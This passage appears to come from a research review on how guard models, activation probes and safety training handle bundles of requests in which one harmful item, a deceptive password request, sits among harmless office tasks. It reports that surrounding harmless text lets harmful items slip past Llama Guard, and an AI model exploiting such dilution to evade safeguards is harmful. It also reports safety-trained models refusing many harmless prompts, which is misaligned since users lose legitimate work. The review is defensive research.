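The drawback is that when the guard misses a harmful item, the main model still receives that item in a bundle. Suppose the guard misses 10% of harmful items, and the model answers 60% of harmful items in bundles but 2% of those sent alone. If the two kinds of error are independent, the harmful completion rate is 6% when only the screening is split and 0.2% when the model also answers each item separately.

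### Screening a text whole or in chunks

Chu and colleagues tested whether guard models miss harmful text when harmless text surrounds it. They put each of their 94 hateful passages second in a sequence of four texts. The other three were always the same news texts, each 250 to 350 words long. A guard model screened either the whole sequence or chunks of up to 300 words, and nine models were available to translate the text that passed. Human annotators then judged the translations. The requested task, translation, was harmless, so the test did not cover harmful requests.

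The table shows how often GPT-5.2 produced a harmful translation with each guard in front of it.

| Guard model | Passage alone | Surrounded, screened whole | Surrounded, screened in chunks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 5.3% | 89.4% | 34.0% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 0.0% | 95.7% | 17.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.0% | 75.5% | 3.2% |
| OpenAI Moderation API | 0.0% | 5.3% | 1.1% |

All three versions of Llama Guard, a family of open-weight guard models from Meta, missed most of the passages when they screened the text whole. Screening in chunks restored almost all of Llama Guard 3's protection. It still missed three of 94 passages (3.2%), too few to distinguish reliably from zero. The results agree with Chen and colleagues' finding that guard models detected more harm when given only the harmful text.

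These rates also depend on the model that the guard protects. When Llama Guard 2 screened the whole text, Gemma produced harmful translations for 9.6% of the passages and Qwen3 for 97.9%. The guard screened the same texts in both cases, so it must have missed at least 92 of the 94 passages. Gemma's rate was low because of its own safety behavior, and a developer who tested the guard only with Gemma would greatly overestimate the guard's effectiveness.

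The Moderation API did far better, with harmful response rates of at most 5.3% for all nine models. Qwen3 translated at least 92 of the passages, so the API probably missed no more than seven. Chu and colleagues write in their introduction that detection fell by at least 25 percentage points for all four guards, but the API's results don't fit that claim.

The API did have an advantage, because Chu and colleagues had used it to select the harmful passages for their collection. It was therefore almost bound to flag them when they appeared alone, and may also have found them more easily in a longer text. All 94 passages came from a single category, hate, and always appeared in the same position. The results may not hold for other positions or other kinds of harm, such as a request to trick a colleague out of a password.

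Checking 300-word chunks with the two older versions of Llama Guard didn't fully protect GPT-5.2. The hateful passages averaged 276 tokens, or roughly 200 words, so a chunk could contain some harmless text or only part of a passage. Splitting a numbered list between its items would avoid both problems, and the results should be closer to those for passages checked alone.

If a document has no clear boundaries between requests, a guard model could screen overlapping windows of text, and the software could flag the whole input if any window looks unsafe. Overlap makes it more likely that at least one window contains the whole of a harmful passage. For example, if each window has 300 words and a new one starts every 150 words, any passage of up to 150 words appears whole in at least one window. But the guard then reads most of the text twice, which takes longer.

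Checking more pieces also creates more chances for a false alarm. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report on two small open-weight guard models, found that the smaller one wrongly flagged 4.3% of harmless prompts on average across seven test sets. If that model's errors are independent, the chance that it flags at least one of the office worker's nine harmless tasks is 1 − 0.957⁹, or about 33%. Blocking the whole list after any flag would be far too strict. If only the flagged items were removed, the office worker would lose 0.4 harmless tasks on average. These figures would probably be lower for office work, because the test sets include harmless prompts on sensitive subjects.

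### Averages that hide one harmful item

Harmless text can also hide harm through averaging. Some detectors, called probes, read the main model's internal activations instead of the words. A probe can give each token a harm score and then combine the scores into one for the whole prompt. If it averages them, every harmless item can lower the result.

*Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (Bosco and Srinivasan, 2026) measured this effect by adding harmless sentences to single harmful requests. The model was Falcon-Mamba 7B, which carries information forward in a running state instead of using attention. The average harm score fell from 7.86 to −3.8, and with eight added sentences the detector flagged only 6% of the harmful requests.

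Harmless prompts, however, scored around −23.69, almost 20 points lower. The detector could still tell the two groups apart, but its threshold was too high. Bosco and Srinivasan lowered the threshold to −18, where the detector wrongly flagged 1% of harmless prompts. It then caught every harmful request they tested, with up to 256 added sentences, because the average score levelled off near 0.

That fix may not be enough for a bundle. The score levelled off where it did because the added sentences scored near 0 on average, much higher than the harmless prompts. Suppose the office worker's nine harmless tasks score −23.69 each, like the harmless prompts, the password request scores 7.86, and all ten are equally long. The average is 0.1 × 7.86 + 0.9 × (−23.69), or −20.5, which is below the new threshold, so the detector would miss the request.

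The new threshold could also cause false alarms. If the added sentences score near 0 even when no harmful request comes before them, the detector would flag a long harmless text made up of such sentences. A developer should therefore choose the threshold using harmless bundles as well as short harmless prompts.

Bosco and Srinivasan's second fix avoids much of this problem by giving more weight to harmful tokens. It weights each token's score *s* in proportion to *e*^(*τs*), where *τ* controls how strongly high scores count. When *τ* is 0, the result is the ordinary average. With *τ* = 1 and the scores in the office example, the password request receives nearly all of the weight, and the combined score stays at 7.86 no matter how many harmless tasks surround it. In the experiment, the weighted score stayed at 57 with up to 256 added sentences, far above its threshold of 6, again with 1% false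 alarms.

Another solution is to use the highest score instead of an average. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) found that probes trained on short prompts worked poorly on long ones. Among the probes tested for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks, one that weights tokens by learned relevance raised too many false alarms on long prompts. Taking the highest-scoring tokens instead worked better and kept a small harmful part of a long prompt from being averaged out.

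A single odd token can produce a high score by chance, so some probes average the scores over short windows of tokens and take the highest average. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) introduced this method for probes, and Kramár and colleagues used windows of ten tokens in the probe they selected. For a bundle, each window could be a whole item. The probe would then score every item separately while the model processed the bundle only once, and the software could identify which item to decline. The scores might not be fully independent, since the activations for one item also carry information from earlier items.

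Probes need little extra computation because the model already computes the activations they read. Kramár and colleagues estimate that checking every prompt with a second model of similar ability could double the cost of running a service. They used a probe to classify the clear cases and sent only uncertain ones to Gemini 2.5 Flash. This combination made fewer errors than Gemini 2.5 Flash alone and cost about a fiftieth as much, though the error estimates were imprecise. Google has deployed similar probes with Gemini.

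A good detector still needs to be paired with a suitable response. Bosco and Srinivasan's system makes one decision per prompt and then steers the model's whole reply towards refusal, so it would probably make the model refuse every request in a bundle. They found that replacing the reply with a fixed refusal message worked just as well, but that would also discard the nine harmless answers.

### Asking the model to check for harm first

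A developer can also ask the main model to check for harm before it starts work. When Chu and colleagues did this with single hateful passages, harmful translations were rare on five of six models and became much less common on GPT-3.5 Turbo. This needs no guard model or extra call, but the main model has to write more.

The instruction also asked the models to think and answer step by step, so extra reasoning may explain some of the improvement. In a control condition, Chu and colleagues told the models not to check. GPT-4 Turbo's harmful response rate rose by 23.4 percentage points, while the other five models' rates hardly changed. This suggests that GPT-4 Turbo often checked without being asked and that the others rarely did.

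The test can't show how many harmless translations the instruction would block, because every passage was hateful. A model that refused everything would have scored perfectly. A developer would need to run the same test on harmless passages before relying on the instruction.

The model could give a verdict on each item in a bundle before answering any of them. It would then judge the password request before writing six helpful answers, so it might not have to start a refusal midway through a reply. But the model would still be judging the items together, so the other items could change its verdicts, as they did in Xie and Alanwar's batches of comments. Checking each item in a separate call would remove that influence but require more calls.

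More reasoning can help when harm isn't stated outright. In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, GPT-oss-120b's average safety ratio at 64,000 tokens rose from 12% at low reasoning effort to 40% at medium and 63% at high. Raising the effort also made the reasoning longer and more expensive.

### Checking the reply as the model writes it

A monitor can read the reply instead of the prompt. This suits bundled requests because an exchange doesn't need to be flagged if the model declined the harmful item. Mishra and colleagues found that when four of their five classifiers flagged an exchange from the prompt alone, they were right 46% to 49% of the time. Including the reply raised this to 58% to 64%.

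They also found that a monitor may not need the whole reply. With only the first 30% of a reply, the classifiers scored about 85% to 95% as high as they did with the full text. The score measures how well a classifier finds harmful replies without flagging safe ones. Stopping a harmful reply early saves computation and limits how much of it the user sees.

This shortcut probably doesn't work for bundles. Mishra and colleagues didn't test bundles, but they acknowledge that harm can appear after a monitor's last check. If the model answers the office worker's ten tasks in order with 200 tokens each, the first 30% of the reply covers only the first three answers, and the deceptive message doesn't begin until 1,200 tokens in. If the harmful request were equally likely to be in any slot, a monitor that stopped reading at 30% would miss its answer seven times out of ten.

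The monitor could instead read the first 30% of each answer. It would still read 600 tokens in total, but it would see the beginning of the deceptive message. The software would have to detect where each answer starts and give the monitor the matching request. The software could then stop or remove the deceptive message and let the model finish the other nine answers.

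## Training models to refuse one request within a bundle

Splitting prompts and screening items both need extra software outside the model. Training could make some of it unnecessary by teaching the model to refuse only the harmful requests in a bundle. No published study appears to have trained a model on bundles that mix harmful and harmless requests. The closest studies used long documents, multiple-choice questions or ordinary single prompts.

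### Why single prompts may not teach selective refusal

Most safety training pairs each harmful prompt with a single refusal. *Refusal Tokens* (2024) starts every training answer with a marker that labels it as a refusal or a normal response. Developers can then adjust how often the model refuses by changing how probable the refusal marker must be before the model uses it. Neither label fits the right reply to the office worker, which contains nine answers and one refusal. A developer could put a marker before each of the ten parts, but the model would first need training examples in that form.

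The refusal also comes at the start of nearly every training answer. *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe* (2024) calls this "refusal position bias" and points out that the model then has to decide from the prompt alone whether to refuse, though the prompt may not contain enough information. In a bundle, refusing at once would be a mistake unless the harmful request came first.

Training examples with a single request don't show a model how to continue after a refusal. In ordinary training data, the reply ends once the model has declined and perhaps suggested an alternative. If an office worker sends ten tasks and only the seventh should be refused, the model needs to decline that one and then complete the last three. A model without examples of this might stop after the refusal, or refuse the last three tasks as well.

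This matters only if models can't combine what they have learned about refusing requests and answering lists. Kim and colleagues' results suggest that they often can't, at least when the prompt discourages refusals.

### Training on long documents

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) built a training set called LongSafety, which is separate from the later test of the same name by Lu and colleagues. It has about 17,000 examples averaging 40,900 tokens. Each example consists of a long text, a question and a safe answer. In some examples the question is harmful or misleading and the text is harmless, and in others part or all of the text is harmful. The set therefore covers harmful requests and harmful material surrounded by other text, but not bundled requests.

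The researchers fine-tuned six models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and tested them on 1,000 multiple-choice questions about similar situations. All six chose the safe response more often after training. Llama 3.1 8B's rate rose from 43.2% to 50.6% and Qwen2.5 7B's from 51.4% to 66.5%. The table shows the average change across the six models for each part of the test.

| Part of the test | Average change | Range across models |
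|---|---|---|
| Harmful question, harmless text | +11.2 points | +4.4 to +25.7 |
| Partly harmful text | +2.1 points | −9.0 to +7.9 |
| Entirely harmful text | +11.6 points | +5.2 to +17.0 |
| Tasks in the training set | +1.3 points | −4.3 to +4.2 |
| Tasks absent from the training set | +11.9 points | +7.3 to +23.0 |

The gains on tasks absent from training are encouraging because they suggest that safe behaviour can carry over to new situations. Oddly, though, the models improved much more on these tasks than on the ones they had trained for. The new tasks may have left more room for improvement. Or the models may mainly have become better at picking the cautious option in a multiple-choice question, which wouldn't necessarily make their written replies safer.

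Of these situations, partly harmful text is most like a bundle with one harmful request, and training helped least there. Llama 3.2 3B got 9 points worse, although Huang and colleagues write that every model improved on every type of harm.

They also tested whether the training examples needed to be long. One version of the training set kept the same questions and answers but removed the long texts. Both versions also included general long-document training. The short version raised Llama 3.1 8B's score from 43.2% to 50.4%, and the long version raised it to 54.5%. Qwen2.5 7B's score rose from 51.4% to 59.1% with the short version and to 63.7% with the long one.

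The short version of the safety examples produced more than 60% of the long version's gain on both models, although Huang and colleagues conclude that short examples can't replace long ones. An ordinary safety dataset, mixed with the same long-document training, raised the scores by only 1.5 and 0.8 points. The choice of questions and answers therefore seems to have mattered more than the length of the examples. Training on bundles might similarly work better than training on the same requests one at a time, but the difference could be modest.

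The training examples contained at most 32,000 tokens, but the average gain stayed at 7.7 points when the researchers raised the limit on test prompts to 128,000 tokens. This is weak evidence that training on small bundles would help with larger ones. The test prompts averaged 41,900 tokens, so most were probably much shorter than the new limit.

### Matched harmless examples

A model can also learn to refuse a format rather than a harmful request. In *When Choices Become Risks*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that many of the 14 models they tested answered harmful questions more often when the questions were multiple-choice. Each prompt contained a single harmful request, so the study did not test bundles. Adding an option to refuse cut GPT-4o's harmful response rate from 34.3% to 1.3%, but cut Llama 3.1 8B's only from 70.0% to 64.7%.

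The researchers then tried to fix Llama 3.1 8B through training, starting with harmful multiple-choice questions paired with refusals. The model began refusing harmless multiple-choice questions too, because every training example in this format ended in a refusal.

The next attempt combined 210 harmful questions with 210 harmless ones in the same format. On 60 new harmful questions, the rate of harmful responses fell from 65.0% to zero. The model refused none of 60 new harmless questions, and its accuracy on them rose from 86.7% to 93.3%.

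This was a small pilot. With no failures in 60 questions, the true rate of harmful responses could still be about 5%, and the rise in accuracy is a difference of four questions. The test questions also had the same format as the training questions, so the result doesn't show whether the model became safer in other formats.

Even so, the failed first attempt suggests a risk of training on bundles. If every list in the training set contained a harmful request, the model could learn to refuse something in every list. Harmless lists would discourage that, but only if they resembled the harmful ones. If the harmful lists were about office work and the harmless ones about cooking, the model could still learn to refuse office tasks.

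### Supervised examples and preferences

Developers usually train a model in several stages, and harmless requests can affect it differently after each one. *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?* (Dai and Patel, 2026) compared three versions of the 32-billion-parameter model OLMo 3.1. The developers saved the first after supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns to imitate written answers, the second after preference optimization, where it learns to favour the better of two answers, and the third after reinforcement learning.

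The researchers gave each version conversations that ended in a harmful request. Earlier turns contained harmless requests with helpful answers, along with 8, 16 or 32 harmful requests that the assistant had apparently answered. Each request had its own turn rather than being bundled into one prompt. The researchers varied the number of harmless turns and measured how often the model complied with the final request.

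After supervised fine-tuning, more harmless turns made the model more likely to comply with harmful requests. Dai and Patel fitted a formula in which the odds of compliance are proportional to (*b* + 1)^0.092, where *b* is the number of harmless turns. Going from 0 to 32 harmless turns multiplies the odds by 1.38, which would raise a 20% compliance rate to about 26%. After preference optimization, the exponent was −0.011, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and it stayed there after reinforcement learning.

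Supervised fine-tuning may therefore have taught the model to be helpful in a way that also weakened its refusals, and preference optimization may have taught it to be helpful without weakening them. But the two stages used different data as well as different methods, so either the data or the method could explain the change. The researchers could compare saved versions of only one model family.

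The results also don't carry over directly to bundles. Llama 3.1 8B complied less often as the number of harmless turns grew, but in Kim and colleagues' bundles it complied far more often when harmless questions surrounded the harmful one. The difference may be because the harmless turns offset the bad example set by the harmful ones, and a bundle with one harmful request contains no such examples.

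Still, preference training has a practical advantage for selective refusal because it directly contrasts the correct reply with likely mistakes. A developer can show the model two replies to the same bundle, one that declines only the password request and one that declines everything, and train it to prefer the first. Supervised fine-tuning shows the model only the correct reply.

### Rewarding safe and helpful replies

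Traditional refusal training teaches the model to decide whether a prompt is acceptable and then either comply or refuse. Neither response is right for a bundle that mixes acceptable and unacceptable requests. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, August 2025) describes safe-completion training, an alternative that OpenAI used to train GPT-5. This training is based on whether the model's reply is safe and helpful, whatever kind of prompt came before it.

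The model first trains on examples of three kinds of response: a full answer, general guidance that leaves out dangerous detail, and a refusal that gives a reason and suggests alternatives. Reinforcement learning follows. One grader gives the reply a safety score *s* between 0 and 1, another gives it a helpfulness score *h* between 0 and 1, and the reward is

*r* = *h* × *s*

A severe violation makes *s* zero, so no amount of helpfulness can compensate for it. A model can still earn a reward for refusing if it explains the refusal well or offers a useful alternative.

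This suits mixed prompts because one reply can be helpful in some parts and cautious in others. The following scores for the office worker's list are invented.

| Reply | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective refusal | 0.95 | 1 | 0.95 |
| Silent omission | 0.90 | 1 | 0.90 |
| Blanket refusal | 0.10 | 1 | 0.10 |
| Completion of all ten tasks | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |

Selective refusal gets the highest reward, and nobody has to label the whole prompt harmful or harmless. Silent omission gets almost as much, however, so the helpfulness grader would need to penalise it clearly.

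The reward could also fail if the safety grader averaged over the reply. Suppose the seventh task is less serious, and answering it would get a safety score of 0.6 on its own. If the grader scores the reply by its worst answer, completing all ten tasks earns 0.6, well below the 0.95 for selective refusal. If it averages over the ten answers, the safety score is 0.96, and completing everything earns slightly more than selective refusal. To avoid this, developers could score each answer separately or let the worst one determine the safety score.

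Yuan and colleagues compared safe-completion with refusal training on two otherwise similar models, using about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT. The safe-completion model's replies were safer when the user's intent was ambiguous and about as safe when it was clearly harmless or malicious. Among safe replies to malicious prompts, those from the safe-completion model scored over one point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale. Human reviewers, who saw only prompts about illicit behaviour, rated 90% of the safe-completion model's replies as safe, compared with 87% for the refusal-trained model. They found the safe-completion model's reply more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model's in 30%.

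The researchers did not test bundles. OpenAI probably used the same training for GPT-5.3 Chat, a later model that answered about half of the harmful questions in Kim and colleagues' bundles. If so, the method doesn't reliably teach a model to refuse only the harmful questions in a bundle, at least when the prompt discourages refusals.

OpenAI's policy for this training also contains a rule that could work against selective refusal. When a user clearly states an intent to cause harm, the model should disengage and politely refuse, even if the information would otherwise be allowed. The rule makes sense for a single request, but in a bundle, a model could apply it to the office worker's spreadsheet formula as well as the password request.

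### Refusals that begin partway through a reply

A model that answers the office worker's list in order has to begin its refusal after six helpful answers. Researchers have worked on the related skill of stopping after a harmful answer has begun. The basic approach is to give the model the beginning of a harmful answer and train it to continue with a refusal. *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe* proposes this general kind of training so that a model can refuse at any point in a response.

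*A2D* (2025) applies a similar idea to diffusion language models, which fill in a reply in rounds. The researchers mark the harmful passages in training replies and teach the model to fill them with the token that normally ends a text. They hide a random fraction of each reply, so the model practises this with varying amounts of the text in place. The model also learns to reproduce safe replies normally, including some to harmful prompts.

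In a bundle of ten requests, a developer could mark only the deceptive message and leave the other nine answers unchanged. The developer would have to replace the marked message with a written refusal, because replacing it with end-of-text tokens would omit it without telling the user.

Late refusals seem harder to train than early ones. The method in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) gives a model extra training at later points in its responses, where earlier safety training had been incomplete. When used to repair three models that had lost much of their safety through fine-tuning, it reduced harmful replies to between 0.3% and 1.0%. But when a reply already began with harmful text, attempts to get a harmful answer still succeeded 44.5% of the time.

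Many models may already be able to refuse partway through a reply. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that, without further training, a model often began to refuse when the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn was inserted into the middle of a harmful reply. The model's internal activations also indicated harm much more clearly at the inserted marker than at the last word the model had written. If the same is true of bundles, training might only need to make the model check for harm at the start of each answer.

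These methods mostly teach a model to refuse after harmful text, but the office worker's model would have to refuse the seventh task after six harmless answers. They also teach refusals that end the reply, so the model doesn't learn to continue to the eighth task.

Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, studied where to put the refusal within the answer to a single request. They split training refusals into a stock statement, such as "I can't help with that", and the reason for refusing, then moved or removed the statement. They trained four base models on 256 safety examples and 1,024 ordinary ones. The table shows how often Llama 3.1 8B answered, after this training, requests from two harmful test sets and two harmless ones, whose requests only look harmful.

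| Form of the training refusals | Harmless requests answered | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Statement at the beginning | 39% and 41% | 2% and 2% |
| Statement in the middle | 58% and 52% | 3% and 3% |
| Statement at the end | 60% and 54% | 2% and 4% |
| Reason only | 71% and 60% | 2% and 6% |

Moving the refusal statement away from the beginning of the answer reduced over-refusal and barely weakened safety. A model can therefore learn to refuse from answers that don't open with a refusal, which bundle training would require. The evidence is indirect, because the text before the statement explained why that request was harmful rather than answering other requests.

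Removing the statement reduced over-refusal most, but it also slightly increased harmful compliance, from 0–1% to 4–6% on Mistral 7B. In a bundle, omitting the statement could also leave the user unsure whether the model had declined a task. Giving the reason first and then a short statement might keep most of the benefit without that confusion.

Reasons that named the request worked better than general ones. Llama 3.1 8B answered 80% and 72% of the harmless requests with specific reasons, compared with 66% and 60% with general ones. A specific reason would also help the office worker see which of the ten tasks the model declined.

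### Over-refusal and shortcuts

Safety training can make a model refuse far too many requests. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* tests SafePATH and STAR-1, two safety-trained versions of the reasoning model R1-Distill-Qwen-7B.

| Model | Safety ratio, explicit requests | Safety ratio, inferred requests | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 72.0% | 34.2% | 1.6% |
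| SafePATH | 100% | 82.3% | 41.2% |
| STAR-1 | 100% | 55.0% | 36.4% |

Both methods look perfect when tested only on explicit requests. They also made the model safer when it had to infer the harmful purpose, but the trained model refused more than a third of the harmless prompts. Those prompts came from XSTest, a collection of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, so the model would probably refuse far fewer ordinary office tasks. Bundle training could also make a model refuse harmless requests, and a developer who measured only harmful completions would miss this.

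Training can also teach a model to refuse requests because of their position. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied StruQ and SecAlign, two training methods that defend against prompt injection, in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*. In prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page, to make the model abandon the user's task. The researchers bundled two unrelated, harmless questions in each prompt. The table gives refusal rates on questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test.

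| Model | First question refused | Second question refused |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 0.5% | 4.0% |
| Llama 3 with StruQ | 6.0% | 90.0% |
| Llama 3 with SecAlign | 3.5% | 34.0% |
| Mistral | 2.7% | 2.3% |
| Mistral with StruQ | 2.4% | 62.2% |
| Mistral with SecAlign | 1.1% | 89.6% |

When Li and colleagues put five harmless questions in one prompt, Mistral with StruQ was less likely to answer each successive question. They attribute this to the training data, where the injected instruction often came late in the prompt. The models seem to have learned to treat late text as suspicious, whatever it contains.

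Some of these refusals may reflect what the defences are meant to do. StruQ trains models to obey instructions in one part of the prompt and treat another part as data. If the second question looked like an instruction in the data, refusing it would be partly intended. But the same behaviour would still fail an office worker who had written all ten tasks and got answers only to the first few.

This shortcut could also make a model look safer than it is. If the training data always put the harmful request near the end, the model might refuse whatever came last. It would then do well on tests with the harmful request in that position, and only a harmless request in the same position would expose the problem.

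A small number of examples can be enough to create a shortcut. In another experiment, Kim and Kim added the stock refusal statement to about 51 of 256 training answers, only those whose prompts contained a particular word. When the word was "shoot", the model answered 72% of harmless requests containing it, such as questions about photography. When they attached the statement to other words, or to none, the model answered at least 88% of them.

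### A proposed training set

The following training set is a proposal, and its sizes are illustrative. It is mainly meant to keep the number of requests, a request's position and the prompt's length from predicting whether the model should refuse.

| Property | Training bundles | Test bundles |
|---|---|---|
| Number of requests | 3, 6 or 12 | 12, 24 or 48 |
| Slot of the harmful request | First, middle or last | Every slot |
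| Length of the prompt | 1,000, 4,000 or 16,000 tokens | 4,000, 16,000 or 32,000 tokens |
| Length of the harmful request | 50 or 300 tokens | 50 or 300 tokens |

The training bundles cover all 54 combinations of these properties, with 20 bundles for each combination, for a total of 1,080 bundles that each contain one harmful request. The harmful request makes up between 0.3% and 30% of a bundle's length. The other requests make up the rest, so a long bundle with three requests might include two documents to summarise.

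Each harmful bundle has a harmless twin that differs in only one request, and the model should answer every request in the twin. For example, the deceptive message in the office worker's list could become a message reminding the colleague to change an old password. With the 1,080 twins included, exactly half of the bundles in every combination contain a request the model should refuse, so the model has to use the content of that request to distinguish harmful bundles from harmless ones.

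*OpenSafeIntent* (2026) offers a way to write the twins. It contains 805 prompts in 115 sets, and the prompts in each set share an underlying task, level of detail and complexity but differ in intent. A language model wrote the prompts, and a judge model checked whether each one expressed the intended degree of harm. The researchers discarded sets that still failed after revision.

The training set should also include a few hundred bundles with two or more harmful requests. Otherwise, the model might learn that a list never needs more than one refusal. Including ordinary single prompts would help the model keep its existing behaviour.

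The target replies answer the requests in order. When the model reaches the harmful one, it gives a short, specific reason, says that it won't do the task, offers a safe alternative if there is one, and continues with the next request. The wording of the refusals should vary so that the model doesn't learn a stock phrase. A random half of the harmful bundles and a random half of their twins could ask for answers in reverse order, as in the slot-rotation experiment.

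After supervised fine-tuning on these replies, the model would train on 4,320 preference comparisons. Each harmful bundle supplies three, with selective refusal ranked above answering every request, refusing the whole bundle, and silently omitting the harmful request. Each twin supplies one, with answering every request ranked above declining the harmless lookalike.

A developer who adds reinforcement learning should score the answer to each request in a bundle separately. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) includes a five-point scale for the severity of refusals. The highest score covers replies that refuse "even safe adjacent requests", which fits a blanket refusal. The paper also uses a simpler judge that decides whether a whole response is a refusal. That judge works for single harmless prompts but could penalise a response that correctly refuses only part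 of a bundle.

The experimenter should train a second copy of the model on the same requests and answers, with one request per prompt. If both copies did equally well on the test bundles, training on bundles would have added nothing. A third copy trained without the harmless twins would show how much they reduce over-refusal.

The test would use new harmful requests and new harmless tasks, and the slot-rotation design would cover every position. It should count all four outcomes for the harmful request, as well as refusals and omissions among the harmless tasks. If 300 bundles of a given size produced no harmful completions, the true rate for that size would be below about 1% with 95% confidence.

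Bundles of 24 and 48 requests are the most important part of the test, because training includes no bundles that long. If the model refuses selectively in bundles of 12 but answers the harmful request in bundles of 48, the training has worked only for bundles of familiar length. If it refuses both the harmful request and the harmless lookalike in the same position in the twin bundle, it has probably learned to refuse requests that look harmful, whether or not they are.
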